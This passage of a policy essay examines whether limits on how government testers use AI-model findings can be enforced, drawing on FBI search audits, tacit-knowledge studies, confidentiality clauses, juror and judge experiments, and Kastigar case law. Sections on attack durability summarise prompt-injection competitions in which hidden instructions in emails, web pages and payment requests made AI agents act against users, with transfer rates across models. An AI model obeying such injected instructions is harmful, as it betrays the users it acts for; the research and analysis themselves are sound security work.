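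The audit covers every search labelled as a search for an American, so it misses any that are mislabelled. Reviewers therefore also sampled 10,667 searches from 19 offices that the FBI had labelled as searches for foreigners, and found 64 that were really for Americans. Most of the mislabelled searches in that year's reviews were apparently mistakes, since one person relying on outdated guidance was responsible for 37 of them.

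In August 2024, Justice Department reviewers learned of a more serious gap. An "advanced filter function" let FBI staff select a foreign target, choose from a list of people in contact with that target, and read those people's messages. The FBI did not treat this as a search, so it did not count each use, and probably did not ask for reasons or approval. The department did not audit this use either. The tool stayed available until early 2025, and the department told the court that it lacked the historical data to check whether the searches had been proper. Just Security argues that the true number of searches in 2024 and 2025 is therefore unknown. The 98.9% compliance rate covers only the searches that the FBI identified as searches for Americans.

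The problem may be wider. According to press reports cited by the Brennan Center, which campaigns for a warrant requirement, the court found in March 2026 that the FBI was using another such tool and that the NSA and CIA had similar ones. The American Prospect (2026) reports that the court told the agencies to re-engineer the tools. The opinion remains secret. Baratta's *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* (2026) reports that the legal deadline for declassifying it passed in September. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) sued to obtain it in late November.

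The filter tool does not refute the second premise, which says only that a system *can* check each operation. The FBI's system could have logged these searches if someone had classified them as searches. But because logging depends on that classification, an agency can report excellent compliance while a whole category of use goes uncounted. Engineers could close the gap, though, once reviewers had noticed it.

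### Auditors who depend on the agency

The Justice Department's reviewers have no independent access to the FBI's search systems. The FBI sends them logs each week, and they must ask it for anything else they need. The FBI's own audit office, created in 2020, has always been short of staff. In March 2025 the FBI told the office's employees that the office would become part of another division and no longer have its own head. The head resigned the following month.

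Interface's *Data bought, rights ignored* (2026) surveyed people who oversee intelligence services in eleven democracies about personal data that the services buy from companies. None reported having audited how the services passed this data on to partners, although most had the power to. Interface wants oversight bodies to receive comprehensive logs. It also wants them to have a full inventory of the databases that the services use, including those on company servers, without which auditors may not know which logs to ask for.

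One remedy is to leave the data with someone else. The National Research Council considered letting telephone companies keep their records and answer the agency's queries, so that the agency would not control the only log. It warned that this could be slow and that the companies might not cooperate. This would be easier for AI testing, since a developer that hosts the tests has its own record of what the testers tried, though not of what they concluded.

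Controls also work less well on senior officials, who may be able to change the rules instead of breaking them. The National Research Council noted that most controls target analysts, and that detecting misuse by people in authority requires several independent audits.

### After the result arrives

Even a perfect guard loses control of information once it delivers an answer. Analysts combine results with other data, process them with programs they wrote, and paste them into ordinary spreadsheets. The National Research Council considers it impractical to track all this in detail. Analysts also share their work. If 200 of them each retrieve 50 items, one person may end up with all 10,000, even though nobody ran a large query. Copies may also end up in another model's training data, and all these copies remain after the original record is deleted.

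When an agency discovers a violation, it may delete the data or recall the reports it sent out, according to the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI, 2026). People who have read a recalled report still know what it said.

The National Research Council admits that an analyst who sees information can misuse it, and compares this to copy-protected music, which anyone can still record with a microphone while it plays. The committee concludes that only the threat of punishment can deter such misuse. To make the threat credible, it proposes detecting access, identifying who accessed the information, and searching the log for suspicious patterns.

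Auditing access logs works well when the access is suspicious. In about a dozen known cases, NSA analysts used the agency's data to track their partners. Someone reading the log can spot such a query because the analyst had no official reason to run it. The analyst in the invented example opened the finding as part of her job and needed no query to misuse it later, so the log would not show the misuse.

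Since the 1970s, intelligence agencies have supported research on systems that pass a record's classification on to everything computed from it. The theory is well understood, but attempts to use these systems have failed because they tend to push results up to the highest classification, where few people can use them. If an agency applied the same rule to people, an analyst who had read one restricted finding might have to treat all her later ideas about AI models as restricted.

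## What an analyst keeps after the records are gone

When an agency destroys the transcripts of a model test on the agreed date, the people who ran the test still remember some of what they learned. The argument's fourth premise is that nobody can delete those memories. How much this matters depends on what they learned, because some of it is much easier to take back than the rest. The table runs from the easiest to the hardest.

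| What a tester has | Can the agency list it? | Can she return it? | Can the agency delete it? | Could a reviewer recognise it in her later work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A transcript of a test | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if she copies from it |
| One working attack | Yes, if she recorded it | The file | The file, but she may remember a short attack | Often |
| A class of weakness | Roughly, from her report | Only the report | Only the report | Sometimes |
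| A method of searching | In part | Only tools and notes | Only tools and notes | Rarely |
| A sense of where to look | No | No | No | Hardly ever |

An analyst can't recite a transcript of hundreds of pages a month later, but a working attack, meaning an input that makes a model do something it should refuse, may be short enough for her to memorise. If she reuses the attack unchanged, a reviewer who still has the old file can match the two. An agency that deletes every copy of the file also deletes what the reviewer would need for that comparison.

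The analyst in the invented example took her knowledge of a class of weakness to her new job. Such a finding fits in a sentence, so she will probably remember it without trying. A reviewer can check whether a later attack belongs to the same class, but a match proves little if other people know about the class too.

An analyst's search method covers what to vary first, which failures are worth following up, and when to give up on an approach. She can put some of this into a manual or a software tool, which the agency can keep. She will use the rest in any later job, and a reviewer will see only that she is good at her work. Her sense of where to look is vaguer still, and if the agency asked her on her last day to declare everything she had learned, she would leave it out because she could not put it into words.

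Transcripts and working attacks are mostly data, while methods and hunches are mostly knowledge. A class of weakness is both, because it is written in a report and the analyst also remembers it.

### Skill that nobody has fully written down

Sociologists call skill of this kind tacit knowledge. The usual example is riding a bicycle, which most people can do and almost nobody can explain. In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins studied how much of it physicists needed to build a new type of gas laser. A Canadian defence laboratory had kept the laser classified for two years, announced it in 1970, and then published papers about it. Collins interviewed scientists at seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and at the five North American laboratories that had helped them.

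Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, although several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had learned from one that already had a working laser, through visits, telephone calls or people moving between laboratories. Four of the 12 transfers he traced involved people moving for a long period.

In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins gave an example of what the papers left out. The wire from a large capacitor to the top electrode had to be short. People who had visited a working laser built a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode. Those who had only a circuit diagram naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the wire too long, and their lasers did not work.

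Even the experts could not reliably list what mattered. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the shape had to be very precise. A laboratory that tried to follow the equations found it impossible. Another filed its electrodes roughly into shape, an American one used pieces of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. An analyst's list of what she learned from testing a model might similarly include things that don't matter and omit things that do.

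Tacit knowledge can take a long time to pass from one group to another. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes a Russian measurement of sapphire that Western scientists took about 20 years to repeat, partly because they lacked the Russians' unwritten know-how.

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, applied the idea to a field whose records governments guard very closely. They interviewed nearly 50 current and former staff of nuclear weapons laboratories and compared the histories of several national programmes. The designers told them that even the best computer models needed human judgement, which people acquired by working beside experienced designers and taking part in tests. Some designers may have stressed this because they opposed a ban on testing, but the minority who favoured a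 ban did not deny it.

The Soviet programme also suggests that documents were not enough. Its designers had a detailed description of the American bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs and set out to copy it. *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper article by the same two researchers, reports that the designers still needed four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to make the original. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because much of the effort went into producing plutonium in a country the war had devastated.

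MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude that nuclear weapons could in a limited sense be "uninvented". Skills decay without practice, and if nobody designed a weapon for perhaps two generations, the last people with the skill would die without passing it on. Their successors would still have the documents but would have to reinvent much of the work.

These findings are partly bad news for purpose limits. If some of what a tester learns was never in a record, deleting records cannot remove it, and she takes it wherever she goes. But someone who steals her report gets less than she has, and her skill will fade if she stops using it. The most worrying case, though, is an analyst who moves from testing models to attacking them, because she practises every day and her skill does not fade.

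Collins could not list everything that passed between the laboratories, but he could map who had learned from whom. An agency can likewise keep a list of who tested a model and where they work now, which also helps with enforcement even if the agency doesn't know exactly what they remember.

The comparison with AI testing is limited because lasers and bombs have to be built, while an attack on a language model is often just text that anyone can copy exactly. Tacit knowledge probably matters little for reusing a known attack and much more for finding a new one.

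### Contracts that let staff use what they remember

Companies that share secrets with each other have the same problem, and some of them deal with it by exempting what people remember. A residuals clause in a confidentiality agreement lets the recipient use general information that its staff retain in their "unaided memory", whatever the rest of the agreement says about confidentiality and use. The usual argument for the clause, as the law firm Morgan Lewis (2017) gives it, is that people find it hard to separate what they learned from one business partner from what they already knew or are developing for someone else. Wyrick's *Nondisclosure Agreements* adds that the clause saves the recipient's staff from having to "unlearn" what they were told.

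Morgan Lewis' *Residuals Clauses vs Feedback Licenses* (2025) describes a software company whose developers pick up undocumented techniques while building an application with a client. A residuals clause lets the company use those techniques on its next project.

The sample wording in Venable (2018) lets the recipient use what its staff remember "for any purpose" but still forbids disclosing the confidential information, except where the agreement allows it. This drops the purpose limit and keeps the disclosure limit, presumably because disclosure is easier to observe. The recipient also has no duty to restrict which projects those staff work on next. Such a restriction is the control best suited to tacit knowledge, because an agency or company can see where people work even when it cannot see what they know.

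Other versions are narrower. The word "unaided" rules out keeping notes, and Minnesota CLE, which trains lawyers, cites a clause that covers only what staff "inadvertently" retain. Farrer & Co's *Remember remember residuals clauses in NDAs* advises companies that disclose secrets to refuse the clause or, failing that, to exclude deliberate memorising. It warns that a market opportunity or a secret inventive step may be very easy to remember. A class of weakness in AI models may be equally easy to remember, so a residuals clause could allow reuse of the most valuable finding in a test report while protecting hundreds of pages of transcripts.

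A rule can distinguish notes from memory because notes are records, but it can distinguish deliberate from accidental memorising only if somebody admits to doing it on purpose. Collins noticed a similar rule among the laser builders, who probably let visitors remember what they saw but not photograph it.

Companies that accept a residuals clause concede that separating their employees' memories from their general expertise is impractical, or at least more trouble than it is worth, but not that it is impossible. Without the clause, the duty of confidentiality also covers remembered information, and Farrer & Co clearly thinks that duty is worth keeping. Courts sometimes have to decide whether people can disregard what they know.

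The framework under Executive Order 14409 is unpublished, so outsiders cannot tell whether it contains anything like a residuals clause. A developer should check for one before signing. If a clause as broad as Venable's sample accompanied a "defence only" rule, the rule would still apply to files but not to anything the analysts remember.

### How long findings stay useful

The best reply to the fourth premise is that memories don't need deleting if they soon become useless. An analyst who remembers a weakness can't hurt anyone with it once nobody uses a system that has it.

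For ordinary software, a flaw loses its value as patches reach users, which can take months. *CVE Breadcrumbs* (2025) found a median of 117 days between the disclosure of a flaw and the first release without it for software libraries in the Apache ecosystem, a large family of open-source projects. A fixed release still has to reach users. *Aftershock* (2026) tracked fixes to the Linux kernel, the core of the Android phone system. The median delay after the original fix was 21.5 days for the monthly Android kernel versions that were vulnerable and 181 days for releases on Google's Pixel phones, though the Pixel figure covers only eight pairs of flaws and phones.

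Some patches also fix only part of a flaw. *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes* (2025) found that developers corrected most incomplete security fixes in the Linux kernel within 50 to 200 days, but one error lasted 1,564 days. *P2Patch* (2026) identified gaps that official fixes had left in other software. Some were still open in August 2026, though not all the gaps were necessarily exploitable. An analyst who remembers the original flaw knows where to check whether the fix was complete, so her knowledge can still be useful after the patch is released.

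AI models age differently, because developers usually replace or retrain them. The best evidence comes from a public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). The 464 participants tried to make AI agents follow malicious instructions hidden in material such as emails and web pages. They made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. The organisers then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all 13 models and two others.

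The share of attacks that worked fell from 45% on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. Part of the drop is because participants had written some of the attacks against the older model, but a tester's stock of working attacks would still have lost much of its value when the new model came out.

Attacks also carried over between companies, though very unevenly. The 44 attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model in the competition, succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on every other model. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, never worked on Opus. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that an attack has to exploit something more fundamental to get past strong safety training. If that is right, security agencies are likely to learn things that carry over, since they test the newest models from companies that put a lot of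 work into safeguards. But 44 attacks is a small sample, and the models date from 2025.

A test on newer models seems to suggest the opposite. In *APort Vault*, Uchibeke (2026) replayed attacks on 14 models acting as payment agents, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. Of 2,809 attacks on agents allowed to pay only certain recipients, 73 made any model pay someone else, and none worked on more than five models. Uchibeke, whose company sells a safeguard for such payments, concludes that switching models would probably defeat a known attack but give no general protection.

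The two results are more similar than they look. Dziemian and colleagues started with attacks that had already worked, while Uchibeke's total includes thousands that never worked on any model. Of the 73 that beat at least one model, 40 beat two or more. But one technique produced most of these successes, so they provide little evidence about attacks in general.

The evidence about classes of weakness is more limited, but it suggests that they last longer than single attacks. The largest family of near-identical attacks in the Dziemian competition worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. The organisers attribute this to something the models share, such as how developers train them to follow instructions. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that many attacks in an earlier competition also carried over, and that competition's organisers warned that different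 AI systems could fail together.

Search methods may carry over best. In *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (2026), a program that had learned to search for weaknesses in one model kept 86% or 98% of its success rate on another, depending on its settings, without retraining.

Expiry therefore helps most with working attacks, which go out of date quickly, but the agency has less need of it there because these are the findings it can most easily list and delete. Analysts also remember classes of weakness and good search methods, which can last longer. A class of weakness can survive until developers change how they train their models, and a good search method may still be useful after that.

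Still, the reply is partly right. A limit on using one working attack may need to last only a few months, which makes it much easier to enforce than a limit that lasts a whole career. In the invented example, the analyst used what she knew two years later, and an attack she had memorised would probably have stopped working by then. None of these studies follows a class of weakness for two years, so it is hard to say how often her idea would still have worked.

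### When others find the same thing

A finding can also lose its value because other people make it independently. *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (Finley, Associated Press, June 2026) reported that Mythos had identified weaknesses in highly sensitive government systems within hours. Its source was a single unnamed official, who said that Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had run the test together and that Mythos could not necessarily exploit the weaknesses that quickly.

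Senator Mark Warner had told a hearing earlier that month that the tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems", citing General Joshua Rudd, the head of the NSA. The official's version is more modest. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*, stresses that the agencies were probing their own networks and that nobody had broken in from outside.

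If one model can find such weaknesses in hours, others may soon do the same. More than 100 cybersecurity experts and industry leaders wrote to the government, saying that Anthropic's Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". They were asking it to lift restrictions on the models, so they had a reason to play down the difference between Mythos and other models, but many said they regularly used other models for security audits.

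A purpose limit protects less when others can easily rediscover what the analyst knows. If rivals will find a weakness within a month anyway, an analyst who misuses her knowledge of it gives her team at most a month's lead. Her sense of where to look is also less useful when a model can search everywhere in an afternoon.

It also makes a breach harder to prove. Imagine that an offensive team exploits a weakness that one of its members once found during defensive work. Before the attack, a reviewer thinks there is a 10% chance that she will pass the finding on. If she does, there is a 90% chance that the team will use it. Suppose first that the team has only a 5% chance of finding and using the weakness without her. Once the attack has happened, the probability that she passed it on is

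(0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 67%.

If the team instead has a 60% chance of finding and using the weakness without her, the same calculation gives 14%. The attack is then very weak evidence that she broke the rule, even if she did.

Some findings are rediscovered more often than others. In the Dziemian competition, four of the five most widely effective families of attacks each came from a single participant, while nine participants contributed to the fifth. In Uchibeke's data, only 24 of 790 sessions produced forbidden payments. These results suggest that human testers often miss what one of them has found, although AI systems that search constantly could change that. Among the laser builders, Collins notes that a British and a French laboratory were at most six months behind the Canadians with one design, but that a simpler one had apparently never occurred to them.

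Discovering something takes access as well as skill. The agencies ran Mythos against their own classified systems, which a foreign service with an equally good model could not easily do. Likewise, few people can test an AI model until its release lets anyone probe it. A purpose limit on their findings therefore gives the most protection in the weeks before release, when outsiders have had no chance to find the same things.

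However, rediscovery is not always independent. MacKenzie and Spinardi caution against overstating the importance of tacit knowledge, partly because knowing that a task is possible encourages people to attempt it and helps them focus their efforts. An analyst could give her new team that advantage by telling them only that a certain kind of system is worth a closer look. Her colleagues might then find the weakness themselves, and a reviewer who asked how they found it would see genuine logs of their search.

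## Whether people can set aside what they know, and how courts test it

The argument's third premise is that a person can use knowledge without doing anything that a system could check. For example, if an analyst's colleagues find a weakness after a hint from her, a reviewer who wants to know whether the hint mattered has to rely on her honesty. Her honesty helps only if she can set aside what she knows. If people could do this on request, the premise would be less worrying, because a sincere promise would remove much of the need for a check.

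### Estimates made as though ignorant

In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff studied hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable than it was. Participants read about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and estimated the chances of four possible outcomes. People who did not know how the war ended gave a British victory about a 34% chance, while those told the British had won gave it about 57%. Fischhoff told other groups that the war had ended differently, and their estimates shifted towards whichever outcome they had heard. In a second experiment, he told people an outcome and asked them to answer as they would have if they had not known it. They still rated that outcome as more likely than uninformed people did.

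In *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings* (1989), Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber paid people to ignore what they knew. One group predicted companies' earnings from figures for earlier years. A second group learned the actual earnings and then tried to guess the first group's predictions, with more money for better guesses. Their guesses leaned towards the actual earnings, which cost them money. When informed people traded assets whose value depended on the first group's predictions, the bias fell by about half.

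Under the planning account of use, a purpose limit requires an analyst to act as someone unaware of the finding would. Participants in these experiments had a similar task, and many could not do it even though they had no reason to cheat.

### Jurors

When jurors hear evidence that the law excludes, such as a very old conviction, the judge usually tells them to disregard it. *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence* (Steblay, Hosch and colleagues, 2006) combined 48 studies of whether this works, with 175 tests and 8,474 participants. The researchers in these studies ran simulated trials and compared the verdicts of people who had heard the excluded evidence with those of people who had not.

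Evidence that jurors were told to disregard still shifted verdicts toward the side it favored, and the instruction did not bring verdicts back to the level of people who had never heard the evidence. According to a summary in Criminological Highlights, there was some sign that the instruction backfired and gave the evidence more weight. The instruction worked better when the judge gave a reason for it, especially that the evidence was unreliable or irrelevant. Jurors were reluctant to give up evidence they thought was informative.

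*Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?* (Sandberg, Neal and O'Hara, 2024) describes earlier experiments that support the same conclusion. When a lawyer made mock jurors suspicious of the motives for introducing the evidence, they reached much the same verdicts as people who had never heard it. People seem able to ignore information fairly well once they stop believing it. This does not help an analyst who tested the model herself and knows the finding is true.

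Whether people can set evidence aside also depends on how memorable it is. Pickel, Karam and Warner (2009) found in two experiments that mock jurors ignored excluded evidence if it was neutral, but not if it was unusual. A new class of weakness in AI models is probably more like the unusual evidence.

Sandberg and colleagues also tried to strengthen the instruction. Some of their mock jurors promised in advance to disregard excluded evidence and advised future jurors on how to do so. These jurors also heard the judge's reason for excluding the evidence and heard the defence lawyer question why the prosecution had raised it. In a study of 624 people, 37.2% of this group convicted the defendant of murder, compared with 46.5% of those who received only the usual instruction.

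This is weak evidence that the additions helped people ignore the excluded evidence. Among people who never heard that evidence, 43.5% convicted, compared with 44.7% of those who heard it without any objection, so there was almost no effect for an instruction to remove. The difference between the strengthened and the usual instruction was statistically significant only in a one-tailed test, which looks for an effect in one direction. If the difference is real, the additions may just have made people more lenient, since people given the strengthened instruction convicted less often than those who never heard the evidence.

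### Judges

Judges are trained to separate admissible from inadmissible evidence, and courts often assume that judges can ignore what they have excluded. Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski, in *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?* (2005), tested this assumption on 265 judges at five conferences. Each judge read several invented cases. For each case, some judges received only the admissible facts, while others also received information they were supposed to ignore. Where judges had to rule on whether to admit that information, the last column of the table counts only those who excluded it.

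| What the judges had to ignore | What they decided | Judges who had not seen it | Judges who had seen it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A $175,000 demand in settlement talks | Average damages | $1,396,000 | $612,000 |
| A $10 million demand in settlement talks | Average damages | $808,000 | $2,210,000 |
| The plaintiff's private talk with his lawyer | Found for the plaintiff | 55.6% | 29.2% |
| An alleged rape victim's sexual history | Convicted | 49.1% | 20.0% |
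| The plaintiff's old fraud convictions | Average damages | $778,000 | $685,000 |
| What a defendant revealed under a promise not to use it | Average sentence | 78 months | 85.9 months |
| What the police found in a search | Found enough grounds for the search | 23.9% | 27.7% |
| A confession taken after the suspect asked for a lawyer | Convicted | 17.7% | 20.7% |

In the first six rows, the information influenced the judges, although the effect of the fraud convictions was only marginally significant. Excluding the information seemed to make little difference. In the third case, a consultant was suing a film studio for a producer credit, and a tape showed that he had never asked for one. Of the judges who ruled that the tape was privileged, 29% found for him, compared with 25% of those who allowed it as evidence, though only 12 judges allowed it.

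Perhaps the judges could have ignored the information but preferred what they saw as a just result. Wistrich and colleagues accept that this is possible in some cases, such as the rape trial, but find it implausible for the settlement demands. No obvious principle of justice would lead a judge to award a man less for a lost arm because he had offered to settle cheaply.

In the last two rows, the judges largely set aside what they knew. The confession was strong evidence of guilt because it included details the police had not told the suspect, yet judges who had read it convicted barely more often than those who had not. The search result is also surprising, because judges in other studies had failed other typical tests of hindsight bias.

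Wistrich and colleagues offer several tentative explanations. When deciding whether a search was justified, judges may rely on rules of thumb, such as distrusting an officer who only claims to have smelled drugs, which leave little room for the search's outcome to influence them. In the confession case, they may have noticed that they were biased and demanded stronger proof to compensate. Higher courts are also more likely to review these two kinds of decision than the others. The samples were also small. If knowing what the search found had changed the share of judges who approved it by 20 percentage points, the experiment would have had only a 57% chance of detecting the change.

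Judges may not know which information they can ignore. In the film case, some wrote on the questionnaire that they would withdraw, and one added a box marked "recuse self" and ticked it. Wistrich and colleagues suggest that judges should perhaps withdraw even when they feel no influence, because the information may still affect them.

### From verdicts to choosing what to investigate

None of these experiments tested intelligence analysts or asked anyone to choose what to investigate. An analyst's task is in some ways easier than a juror's, because a juror has to reach a verdict, while an analyst can leave a whole type of target to someone else. But if she avoids every idea that resembles the restricted finding, her team also loses ideas she would have had without seeing it. Some mock jurors overcorrected in a similar way, treating the side that had objected to the evidence better than if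 they had never heard it.

The analyst's task is harder in a more important way. The jurors and judges knew exactly which information to ignore and had read it minutes earlier, but an analyst may have forgotten where an idea came from, and then she cannot set it aside. A judge who suspects bias can demand stronger proof before convicting, but an analyst has no similar way to adjust for an idea that occurs to her first.

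The results therefore suggest that training and good faith would not be enough, though they don't show how large the effect on analysts would be. The judges' successes suggest that an agency could try giving its offensive teams a fixed order in which to test approaches, and having a second person review any departure from it. An analyst would then have less room to follow a hunch, and would expect someone to question her if she did.

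The experiments also show why influence is hard to prove in a single case. If the 24 judges who excluded the tape had decided like those who never heard it, about 13 would have found for the consultant, but only seven did. The tape therefore probably changed about six decisions, but nobody, perhaps not even the judges who made them, can say which six.

### Lawyers who may not see a competitor's secrets

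A lawsuit can force a company to show its secrets to a competitor's lawyers. A protective order, the court's rules for handling such material, normally limits use of the material to the case. In *FTC v. Exxon* (1980), a case over Exxon's purchase of an electrical equipment maker, a federal appeals court considered whether Exxon's own lawyers could see confidential information. The court wrote that it is "very difficult for the human mind to compartmentalize and selectively suppress information once learned", however good a person's intentions are.

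Junker (1984), in *Protective Orders and Exclusion of Corporate Counsel From Access to Confidential Information*, gives the example of a company's patent lawyer who often suggests tests an inventor could run to support an application. If the lawyer has seen a competitor's technology, he has to work out which tests he would have suggested without seeing it, which Junker considers impossible. The analyst who tells her new team where to start faces the same problem.

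Courts that kept company lawyers away from confidential material also pointed out that a breach would probably go unnoticed, and that penalties were weak or hard to apply. Junker, who had worked for a US trade agency, replies that the same objections apply to lawyers from outside firms. Outside lawyers have the same kind of memory and professional duties, yet courts routinely let them see everything.

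In 1984, in a case brought by U.S. Steel, another appeals court rejected a blanket ban on company lawyers. It held that judges must look at each lawyer's actual work, especially whether the lawyer takes part in "competitive decisionmaking". This means advising on decisions, such as prices or product design, that are made using similar information about a competitor.

In *Federal Trade Commission et al v. Sysco Corporation et al*, Judge Mehta (2015) applied this test to a merger of two food distributors. He did not doubt the integrity of Sysco's chief legal officer, but still barred him from the confidential material because he attended weekly executive meetings that might discuss prices and purchasing, and assessed competitors as possible acquisitions. Mehta gave access to three other lawyers for the two companies, who had no part in such decisions. They had to read the material through individual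 logins or at an outside firm's offices, the companies had to report any suspected misuse, and anyone who broke the order faced a personal fine of up to $250,000.

A judge can apply this test by looking at a lawyer's job description, without knowing what the lawyer thinks. In its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Plaintiff Federal Trade Commission’s Motion* (2024), the FTC, a competition regulator, asked a Texas court to deny a lawyer access to the most sensitive documents in a case against an anaesthesia company. It cited her LinkedIn profile, which said that she gave executives "key guidance on corporate strategies". The FTC also argued that confidential information can give a company an advantage over firms that do not compete with it, for example when it negotiates with insurers.

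By the same test, an analyst who helps choose foreign systems to attack should not read a developer's findings, however trustworthy she is. At a dual-mission agency, this could rule out many of the people best qualified to test models. Courts face a similar trade-off when they weigh the risk of misuse against the harm to a company's defence if its lawyers cannot see the evidence. The test also looks at a person's current job, so the analyst in the invented example would have passed it while she was doing defensive work.

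### Making the government prove where its evidence came from

The competitive-decision rule applies before anyone sees the secret, as do arrangements that keep teams apart. US criminal law also has a rule for what happens afterwards. The Fifth Amendment protects people from having to testify against themselves, but the government can compel testimony by granting immunity. In *Kastigar v. United States* (1972), witnesses who had refused to answer a grand jury's questions argued that this immunity had to include a promise never to prosecute them for the crimes in question.

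The Supreme Court disagreed. It held that the government may still prosecute such a witness if it uses neither the testimony nor anything derived from it, which means it can't use the testimony as an investigative lead either. The government must then prove that its evidence came from "a legitimate source wholly independent of the compelled testimony". Prosecutors cannot meet this burden just by denying that they used the testimony.

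Justice Thurgood Marshall dissented because he thought the rule could not work. The government holds all the evidence about how it ran its investigation, so a defendant can seldom contradict its account. Marshall argued that even an honest prosecutor cannot be sure that none of the hundreds of investigators used the testimony. His objection applies at least as well to an intelligence agency, where a finding may pass through many people before it influences an operation.

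Courts disagree about how much immunised testimony can influence a prosecutor's thinking before it breaks the rule. In *United States v. McDaniel* (1973), a federal prosecutor had read a defendant's testimony before realising that it was immunised. An appeals court ruled against the government because he could not have wiped the testimony from his mind while preparing the case. Another appeals court held in *United States v. Mariani* (1988) that a merely tangential influence on a prosecutor's thinking does not break the rule. If the same rule applied to the analyst, her suggestion about where to start would probably count as a forbidden lead. A vaguer influence on which approaches seemed promising to her would be the kind that courts disagree about.

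### Witnesses who had heard too much

The most famous case under the *Kastigar* rule is that of Oliver North, a member of President Reagan's National Security Council staff. In July 1987 North testified to Congress, under immunity and on live television, about secret arms sales to Iran and support for rebels in Nicaragua. The independent counsel, Lawrence Walsh, wanted to prosecute him, so his team sealed evidence it had collected before the testimony and avoided news reports about what North said. A jury convicted North on three counts in 1989.

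In *United States v. North* (1990), an appeals court set the convictions aside. The prosecutors had avoided North's testimony, but many of their witnesses had watched or read it. The court held that it would also be forbidden use if the testimony had refreshed the witnesses' memories or changed what they said at the trial. It ordered the trial judge to check the evidence witness by witness and, if necessary, line by line. At the hearing in 1991, Robert McFarlane, a former national security adviser and an important witness, said that North's testimony had influenced his own, and Walsh dropped the case.

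In *United States v. Allen* (2017), the problem was a single witness who had read the defendants' compelled testimony. Britain's financial regulator had compelled two former Rabobank traders, Anthony Allen and Anthony Conti, to answer questions about manipulating Libor, a benchmark interest rate. US prosecutors avoided the transcripts, but the regulator gave them to a third trader it had also been investigating, Paul Robson. He read them closely and took notes, then pleaded guilty in the United States and testified against the other two.

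A jury convicted both men, but the appeals court threw out the convictions and dismissed the charges. It held that when a witness has been substantially exposed to compelled testimony, prosecutors must at least prove that the exposure did not shape, alter or affect the evidence they used. Robson's general denial that the transcripts had influenced him was not enough. The experiments on judges support the court's caution, since a witness may sincerely deny an influence that he has not noticed.

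Derivative use in someone's head is hard to observe, as the third premise suggests, but a court can still enforce a limit on it. The appeals courts treated witnesses' exposure to the testimony as a reason to demand proof from the government that it had not been used, and the government lost if nobody could tell. This burden is heavy. In both cases the prosecutors had taken care to avoid the testimony themselves, but they still lost because other people had seen it.

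Who bears the burden of proof can decide a case. In the earlier example, an offensive team had a 60% chance of finding and using a weakness without help, and the probability that its member had passed on her finding was 14%. A developer that had to prove misuse would lose. If the team had to meet the *Kastigar* standard instead, it would have to show how it actually found the weakness, so arguing that it would have found it anyway probably would not be enough. A provenance record, which people make as they work to document where an idea came from, could settle the question. Walsh's sealed evidence served a similar purpose, since nobody could have derived it from testimony that North had not yet given.

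### Rebuilding a case to hide its source

Investigators sometimes create an independent source after the fact. Criminal Legal News describes this practice, called parallel construction, as reaching a conclusion by a secret or inadmissible method and then assembling separate evidence to present in court. It applies the term to a course that taught police to analyse emergency calls, citing a ProPublica investigation which found that officers who took the course had carefully kept its contents from defendants.

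Reuters reported a more systematic example in August 2013. A unit of the Drug Enforcement Administration was passing on tips from intelligence intercepts, wiretaps and informants, and told agents to leave its role out of their reports and testimony. The unit might tell agents only to look for a certain vehicle at a certain truck stop. The local police would then find a reason to stop the vehicle and search it with a drug dog. Officials defended the practice as a lawful and long-established way to protect sources.

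Every entry in the resulting file may be true. The driver committed a traffic offence, and the dog reacted to the drugs. The file omits only why the police were waiting for that vehicle. A *Kastigar* hearing is supposed to establish this, but a judge who does not know about the tip has no reason to ask about it.

An offensive team's logs have the same gap if the team started from a colleague's hint, even if nobody meant to deceive anyone. A reviewer should ask why the team chose to search where it did, as well as how it found the weakness. A record of the search doesn't show the reason for that choice, and the team can easily tidy up a record it writes later. The most useful record is a dated list of the options the team considered before it chose, with the names of everyone who made a suggestion.

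### Who can demand proof

A criminal defendant is in an unusually strong position to demand such proof. The charge is public, so he knows the government has acted against him. He has usually given the compelled testimony himself, so he knows what to ask about. A judge can order a hearing and dismiss the case if the government does not meet its burden.

Even a defendant loses this advantage if the government hides the source. The law on Section 702 surveillance requires prosecutors to tell defendants when they plan to use evidence derived from it. The Justice Department first gave a defendant such notice in October 2013, five years after Congress passed the law. Until then, defendants could not challenge the surveillance behind their cases because they did not know about it.

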